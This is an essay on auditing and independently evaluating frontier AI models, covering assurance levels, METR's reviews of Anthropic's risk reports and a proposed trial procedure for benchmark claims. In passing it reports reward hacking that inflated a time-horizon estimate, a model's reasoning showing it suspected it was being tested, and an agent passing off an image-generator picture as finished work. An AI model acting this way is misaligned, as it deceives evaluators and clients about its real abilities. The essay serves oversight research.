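Access levels describe what an evaluator may see. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe how far a reader can rely on the conclusion:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and speak mainly about one system.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also look at the company as a whole.
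- **AAL-3** takes still fewer assumptions for granted. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. Its subject is safety and security, but its levels apply just as well to benchmark scores. If a company shows an auditor logs of three runs, an AAL-1 audit can confirm that the published score matches one of them, but it is harder to confirm that there was no fourth run. The auditor could compare the logs with the company's record of computing use, but the company keeps that record too. IBM's late release of Deep Blue's logs left the same doubt about whether a company's own records are complete.

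Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An audited score would then lapse if the company replaced the model but kept its name.

Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and the testing company UL Solutions. Some of these organisations would gain work if companies adopted the proposal. Neither this proposal nor the scheme for access levels has legal force, and the two are not entirely independent, because Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood co-wrote both.

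### OpenAI's playbook

Developers have their own ideas about good evaluation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, asks evaluators to state which of three kinds of claim they are testing. Each needs a different scaffold, which OpenAI calls a harness:

- To find out what a model can do at its best, the evaluator should use the strongest credible scaffold and a budget that a capable user might spend.
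- To compare models, the evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared scaffold or a small set chosen in advance.
- To test safeguards, the evaluator should attack them as a determined adversary would, with that adversary's tools and budget.

The first case sometimes has no natural stopping point. When AISI raised a model's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says a report should call such a result a lower bound.

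Evaluators should also check whether the model earned its score by doing the tasks as intended. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. It first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, in which the model exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

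Some checks depend on access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But OpenAI also let Apollo read the model's written reasoning, and in 52% of samples it showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have found the result too reassuring.

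OpenAI wants reports to include the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out performance, and the validity checks. This list covers most of a capability claim, though it has no separate entry for human help. It leaves out who paid and who could block publication, and it allows companies to withhold details for security or confidentiality.

The playbook suggests OpenAI's Codex CLI as a possible shared scaffold for comparing programming agents. Anyone can inspect its code, but OpenAI's models may be better suited to it than rival models are. An evaluator could test for this by repeating the comparison in a scaffold from another company.

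### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models. A developer wants its model to look capable in an advertisement, but may find it more convenient for the model to look limited in a risk report. An outside check is useful for catching overstated capabilities in advertisements and understated ones in risk reports.

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the third is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also includes a review by Claude, which belongs to the model family being assessed.

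METR itself published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. METR had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called its own review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

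METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" for two main reasons: it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

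Readers of the public report could not have found the second problem. The conclusion also will not hold for long, because an argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve.

By then the terms had changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team got workspace and company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic could no longer veto METR's conclusions but kept the right to redact sensitive details.

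METR used its new access to produce a report on 5 November. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised its finding as Anthropic developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR therefore had to ask readers to trust its judgement, although it had seen far more than in October, when it could publish all of the little it saw.

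The new terms let METR say when Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell roughly how much is missing, which they can't do with most company announcements.

The private version of the August report shows what access can add. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private text put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been accurate, but it made an uncertain estimate close to a threshold sound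 safely below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Government access before release

A government could demand evidence that a nonprofit can only request. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

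Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as licensing in practice.

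The administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, outsiders can't check which tests officials run, what result would delay a release, or whether a company can dispute a finding. The public can be sure of only one thing about the five jobs, which is that the developer no longer decides everything.

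Secrecy may be reasonable for a test of whether a model can help make a weapon. But a model's release after such a test gives customers almost no evidence that its advertised scores are accurate. Officials have no obvious reason to check a company's mathematics results, and they might have reason to delay a model that performs exactly as advertised if it has a dangerous ability.

Anthropic says it signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

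### The developers' case for limits

Developers give three main reasons for restricting access, and each has some force.

Outside evaluators could leak dangerous details. An evaluator who studies a model's safety filters learns how to get past them, and may need a version without filters. The AISI incident shows that even a careful government tester can lose control of such a version.

Testing can also expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that the probabilities a model gives for its next word can reveal its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Anthropic said its November redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." A company might use that reason too broadly, but anyone worried about an AI race should hesitate to dismiss it.

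Access takes up staff time as well. Somebody has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release.

Other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name.

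These measures protect information while an evaluator reads it, but they don't help the public judge the conclusion. One partial remedy is to publish the finding and send the full report to a few people with the authority to act on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Another partial remedy is to state what difference the redactions made, as METR does. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions.

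### Do dependent evaluators go easy?

Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges observes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

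METR's record gives only limited support to the charge that it goes easy on Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether AI could automate research. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic still gave METR more access a few months later.

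In that review and in both of its autumn reviews, though, METR faulted Anthropic's evidence or its threshold and still agreed that the risk was low. An honest evaluator might well do that if the risk was low, but so might one who avoided the most damaging conclusion, and readers can't tell which is the case while much of the evidence is secret. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

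The objection about authority is harder to answer. The October terms removed Anthropic's veto, but Anthropic wrote them and could end the arrangement. Any evaluator without legal powers has this weakness, including AISI when it tests a model before release.

Even a fully independent auditor might lack a good method. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly check, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would undermine human control. Capability claims are easier to check, because a model either solved 80% of a set of problems or it didn't, and an outsider with fresh problems needs far less access to find out.

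The best evidence on fees comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The experiment randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which auditors were allocated at random, received a fixed fee from a common pool, and had their readings randomly checked. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The new system made them 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

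The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. It supports the call by Brundage and colleagues for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and new ways of paying auditors. METR has largely avoided the fee problem by relying on donations. A common pool could also pay for the model use that METR now gets free, but access to unreleased models and internal records would still require the developer's consent or a law.

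## A trial procedure for frontier models

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can do freelance work to a professional standard. In the same table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's claim is a good candidate for a trial because the gain is large and the index covers work people pay for.

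### The index and its judges

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include floor plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost over $10,000. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version. The agent's work passes if a majority judge that it is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

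The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean Fable 5.2 can do 41% of all remote work.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the scores without stating who ran the agents, who judged the results or what each agent could spend. It refers readers to the system card, a technical report on the model, for the methods. Scale Labs, part of a company that sells data to AI developers, does the human judging for the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs' judges therefore probably marked Fable 5.2's work too. A matching entry on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, would be good evidence that they did.

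It matters whether the judges were people. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that developed the index with Scale Labs, also tried an AI judge. The AI judge had matched human judges on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. If a judge with the same bias had produced the 41.3%, the human figure would be about 14 to 18%. There is no particular reason to think Anthropic used an AI judge, but naming the judges would remove the doubt.

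### The margin of error

Each of the four scores in Anthropic's table matches a whole number of projects out of 240:

| Model | Score | Projects passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35.0% to 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 16.1% to 26.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 15.7% to 26.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 13.1% to 22.8% |

Fable 5.2's margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4125 × 0.5875/240), or 6.2 points. It passed 49 more projects than Astra, a lead of 20.4 points. Even if the two models had worked on separate sets of projects, the margin of error on that lead would be only about 8 points, so the lead is too large to be luck. The order of the other three is much less certain, since Opus 5.5 beat Astra by a single project.

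### Nine steps

This section proposes a procedure with nine rules. All of them come from the chess arenas, registers and evaluators described so far, but none of those sources applies all nine.

1. The developer registers the claim and the scoring rules before the test.
2. The evaluator freezes the entrant and records a fingerprint of it.
3. Every entrant runs on the same fixed budget, and may also enter a class with no limit.
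4. The evaluator draws tasks that no entrant has seen.
5. All entrants attempt the same tasks, and the evaluator compares them task by task.
6. The evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance.
7. The judges don't know who produced the work.
8. The evaluator publishes the logs, the failures and every attempt.
9. Developers can appeal against a result but can't block it.

### Registering the claim and freezing the entrant

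Fable 5's score on the same index shows why the scoring rules should be set before the test. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that American export controls cut off the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* gave the score as 16.1%, which excludes the other 22. Counting them as failures gives 14.6%. The Center's later figure is 15.8%, or 38 projects out of 240. A developer could honestly report any of the three, but one who can choose after the test will probably choose the highest.

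For Fable 5.2, the register would list the rival, the judges, the budget and the effort setting. Anthropic's table gives each model's score at its highest available effort unless it states otherwise, but Fable 5.2's score on this index is marked "high", which is not the model's highest setting. Using that setting may have lowered the score, or Anthropic may have tried several settings and reported the best. An entry written beforehand would show whether Anthropic had chosen the setting in advance. Registration takes only a few hours, but it could reveal an unannounced product. The developer can avoid this by depositing a hash of the entry and publishing the text on release day.

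A hash of the weights isn't enough to identify this entrant. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model with different safeguards, so both would have the same hash. If Fable's safeguards flag a request about hacking or biology, an older Claude model may answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers of Fable 5 had to decide whether to accept the substitute's answer or score the task as a failure, and in one index the substitute took over on about 8% of tasks. Floor plans and animations should rarely trigger the safeguards, so substitutions probably have little effect on the 41.3%, but the evaluator should still count them.

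Freezing the model would also mean that outside tests apply to the version on sale. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", which fits the gain on the index. But METR tested an early snapshot and dated its observations 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. The developer would have to keep one version online throughout the trial and disclose its settings.

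### Budgets and new tasks

The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project but capped Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at $50 per project. It gave Fable 5 a higher cap because its tokens cost more and the Center wanted few projects to reach the limit. Each agent worked with a second agent that criticised its output and sent it back for revision until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center found that with this process a larger budget produced better work, so the unequal caps could have widened Fable 5's lead.

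In the fixed class every entrant would get $150 per project, or at most $36,000 for 240 projects. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, so the same money buys 25% more tokens. That advantage should count, because customers get it too.

In the unlimited class, the developer would choose the budget, pay for the computing and disclose the total. For Fable 5.2, this class would show how much the higher effort settings add to its score. Those settings may be expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model averaged $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on a different set of tests, the highest cost of the 73 models it compares.

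The index keeps 230 of its projects private, but every test sends the project briefs to the developer's servers. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Keeping the data for this purpose isn't training, but after a year of tests the projects are no longer strictly unseen by the developer.

Freelancers sold their old projects for an average of $41, and about two in five projects passed the researchers' checks. At that price and pass rate, 240 new projects would cost about $25,000, plus the time to review them. If Fable 5.2 fell to 30% on the new projects while Astra stayed at 21%, a leak of the old projects or tuning to them would be a likely cause. The evaluator should also ask how the freelancers made their work, because a professional's file from 2026 may be partly made by AI.

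### Pairs and repeat runs

All the models in Anthropic's table presumably faced the same 240 projects, so comparing them project by project would require their individual results but no new tests. The margin of error on Fable 5.2's lead over Astra would fall to 5.1 points if Fable 5.2 passed every project that Astra did, and rise to 9.6 if they had no passes in common. The lead is clear in both cases. Comparing by project matters more for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, whose totals differ by eight projects.

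Repeat runs on the same projects would show how much the score varies by chance. Suppose Fable 5.2 always passes 39 projects, never passes 81 and has an even chance on each of the other 120. It would average 99 passes, with a standard deviation of √(120 × 0.25), or about 5.5 projects. A developer who ran the test five times and published the best result would gain about 2.7 percentage points on average. That could matter in a close contest, but it is far too small to produce a 20-point lead.

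The evaluator could run every project once, then run a random 40 of them twice more. At $150 each, the 80 extra attempts would cost up to $12,000 per entrant.

### Blind judges and a second professional

In 2025 any two of the index's judges agreed on 94.4% of verdicts. But almost all the work failed, and two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 41%, random judges would agree only 52% of the time. The 2025 figure is therefore weak evidence of how reliably people can mark Fable 5.2's work. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and giving them more time. The judges had spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project.

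The judges also know which version is the professional's, because they use it as the standard. A blind judge would see the two versions in random order and decide whether a client would accept each one. Blinding could move the 41.3% in either direction, since judges may be harsh on work they know came from an AI or impressed that an AI did it.

The score also needs a human comparison. If a second professional did the same jobs, judges might find the work as good as the first professional's 90% of the time, or only 50%. If the rate were 50%, a score of 41.3% would be close to human performance. Hiring people to redo 60 projects at the average price of $633 would cost about $38,000 and estimate that rate to within 12 or 13 percentage points.

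### Publication and appeals

A list of the 99 projects would show what kind of work Fable 5.2 can do and how much that work is worth. In 2025 the leading agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 that all the projects were worth. Anthropic's table has no equivalent figure for Fable 5.2.

Logs help to catch fakes. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it built was crude. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice, whereas the log would show the call to the image generator. However, publishing full logs would expose the clients' files and give rival companies material for distillation. The evaluator could publish full logs only for projects it is retiring and show the rest to an auditor.

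An appeal should replace the review process used for METR's summary on Mythos 5.2, in which METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final version. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. Under the proposed rule, a developer would have two weeks to object in writing, and the evaluator would publish the objection and the answer. A new panel would rejudge the disputed projects.

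Rivals should be able to dispute passes as well. Mazeika and colleagues audited every piece of AI work that the judges had passed, so the audit could lower a score but never raise it. If only the entrant could appeal, appeals would bias scores upward instead.

### What the trial would cost

The estimates below assume three judges per project, each taking half an hour at $60 an hour.

| Step | Money | Time | Disclosure |
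|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Almost none | Hours | The claim, sealed until release |
| Freeze | Keeping one version online | Length of the trial | Settings, safeguards, hash |
| Two budgets | Up to $36,000 per entrant; the developer pays for the unlimited class | Days | Spending and tokens |
| Unseen tasks | $25,000, shared | Months, before the trial | None until the tasks retire |
| Pairing | None | None | Result of each project |
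| Fixed runs | Up to $19,000 per entrant, with judging | Days | Every run |
| Blind judging | $22,000 per entrant, plus $43,000 shared for the second professionals | One to two weeks | Each judge's vote |
| Publication | Staff time | Weeks | Logs of retired tasks |
| Appeal | $4,000 per entrant for 40 disputed projects | Two weeks | Objections and answers |

A trial of Fable 5.2 against Astra would cost about $230,000, not counting staff or the unlimited class. That is less than the first estimate of the cost of o3's single expensive run on the ARC puzzles. A developer would probably find disclosure harder to accept than the cost.

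### Signed test results

Even with all nine steps, an evaluator who reaches a model through the company's servers has to trust the company about which model answered. Cryptographic attestation would replace some of that trust with a signature from the hardware. Certain processors have a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and a secret signing key that the manufacturer vouches for. A test could use them as follows:

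1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, and the evaluator publishes a hash of the tasks.
2. The processor loads the weights and software into its protected area and computes their hashes itself.
3. The model does the tasks there.
4. The processor signs a statement that ties the parts together.

With H for a hash, the signature is

signature = Sign(secret key; H(weights), H(software), H(tasks), H(answers))

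Anyone could check the signature on the 41.3% run with the matching public key, without seeing the weights or the tasks. The signature would show that particular weights and software had produced the 240 pieces of work, but not that the judges were fair or that there had been no earlier runs.

Much of the technology exists, but not in a form that would stop a developer determined to cheat. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI models in use, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial production. That readiness assumes a cooperative company. The threats Ansari lists include a company that subverts attestation or lies about which model it is running, which an evaluator would want to rule out. A developer that controls the data centre also has physical access to the chips that are supposed to check its claims.

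The index would be an especially hard case because an agent may work for 24 hours on a desktop with more than 30 applications while the model runs on other machines, and each part would have to sign its share. Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a given model produced an answer, without a trusted chip. But for a model of this size, computing the proof would take far more work than computing the answer. Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research and pilots for the assurance levels that could rule out deception. Until that work succeeds, evaluators will have to rely on frozen versions, logs and repeat tests.

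### Fast releases and absent entrants

The top score on the index rose from about 16% in July 2026 to 41.3% in November, so a trial that began by collecting tasks for three months could finish with an obsolete winner. The evaluator can avoid this by collecting tasks all year and admitting models as they come out, much as CCRL adds new engine versions to its lists. The runs, judging and appeal would then take about five weeks. Some results would still arrive after a newer model's release, and these would be more useful for measuring progress than for choosing a product.

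Developers may also decline to enter. Stockfish was missing from the last WCCC, but this did little harm because anybody could download it, and CCRL and TCEC had already tested it. An evaluator can likewise buy access to any public model and run the fixed-budget class without the developer's help, but would then have no hash, no unlimited class and no guarantee that the model stayed the same.

Chess practice offers no good solution when a developer doesn't enter a model and nobody outside the company can use it. Volunteers were able to rebuild AlphaZero's method as Leela, but they would have much less chance with a frontier model, because developers publish less about their methods and training costs far more. The evaluator can only list the missing models and describe the winner as the best of those tested. Anthropic does the first in its table by leaving a blank for Google's Gemini 4. Buyers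 have more power than organisers to get developers to take part. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require safety audits when they buy AI, and a similar condition for capability claims would give developers a reason to enter.

### Abilities too dangerous to contest in public

Floor plan design can be tested in public because a leaked plan would hurt nobody, but a public contest in designing pathogens would be reckless. Chess organisers never had to keep a winning move secret for safety, so their rules don't help with tests of dangerous capabilities.

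Part of the procedure still works when the tests are private. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's summary of an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on scientific problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Publishing these figures gives the public some idea of the level of risk without revealing dangerous methods.

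Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next biology threshold, but complained that it was unclear what result would have crossed it. Anthropic could register the score required to cross it before the exercise without revealing any questions. A second evaluator could then repeat the grading in private. The public still could not judge whether the tasks were any good, which seems unavoidable.

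### Tuning to the ranking

If customers care about a ranking, companies will train for it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to preparing a high school student specifically for the SAT. Some tuning for the Remote Labor Index would be welcome, since a model trained on thousands of floor plans may draw better ones for paying clients. The score becomes misleading when the improvement doesn't carry over to work outside the test.

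A different test of similar work can reveal tuning. Hong and colleagues gave models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the available marks, and they were also close on the Remote Labor Index. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This doesn't contradict the 41.3%, because a model can match a freelancer on two-fifths of self-contained projects and still fall short as an employee. But if Fable 5.2 had more than doubled its predecessor's score on one test and hardly improved on the other, it would be reasonable to suspect tuning.

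The evaluator can also change what the index covers. Mazeika and colleagues judged 43 of Upwork's categories suitable but ended up with projects from only 23. An evaluator could buy projects from some of the other 20 without announcing which, and see whether Fable 5.2 keeps its lead there.
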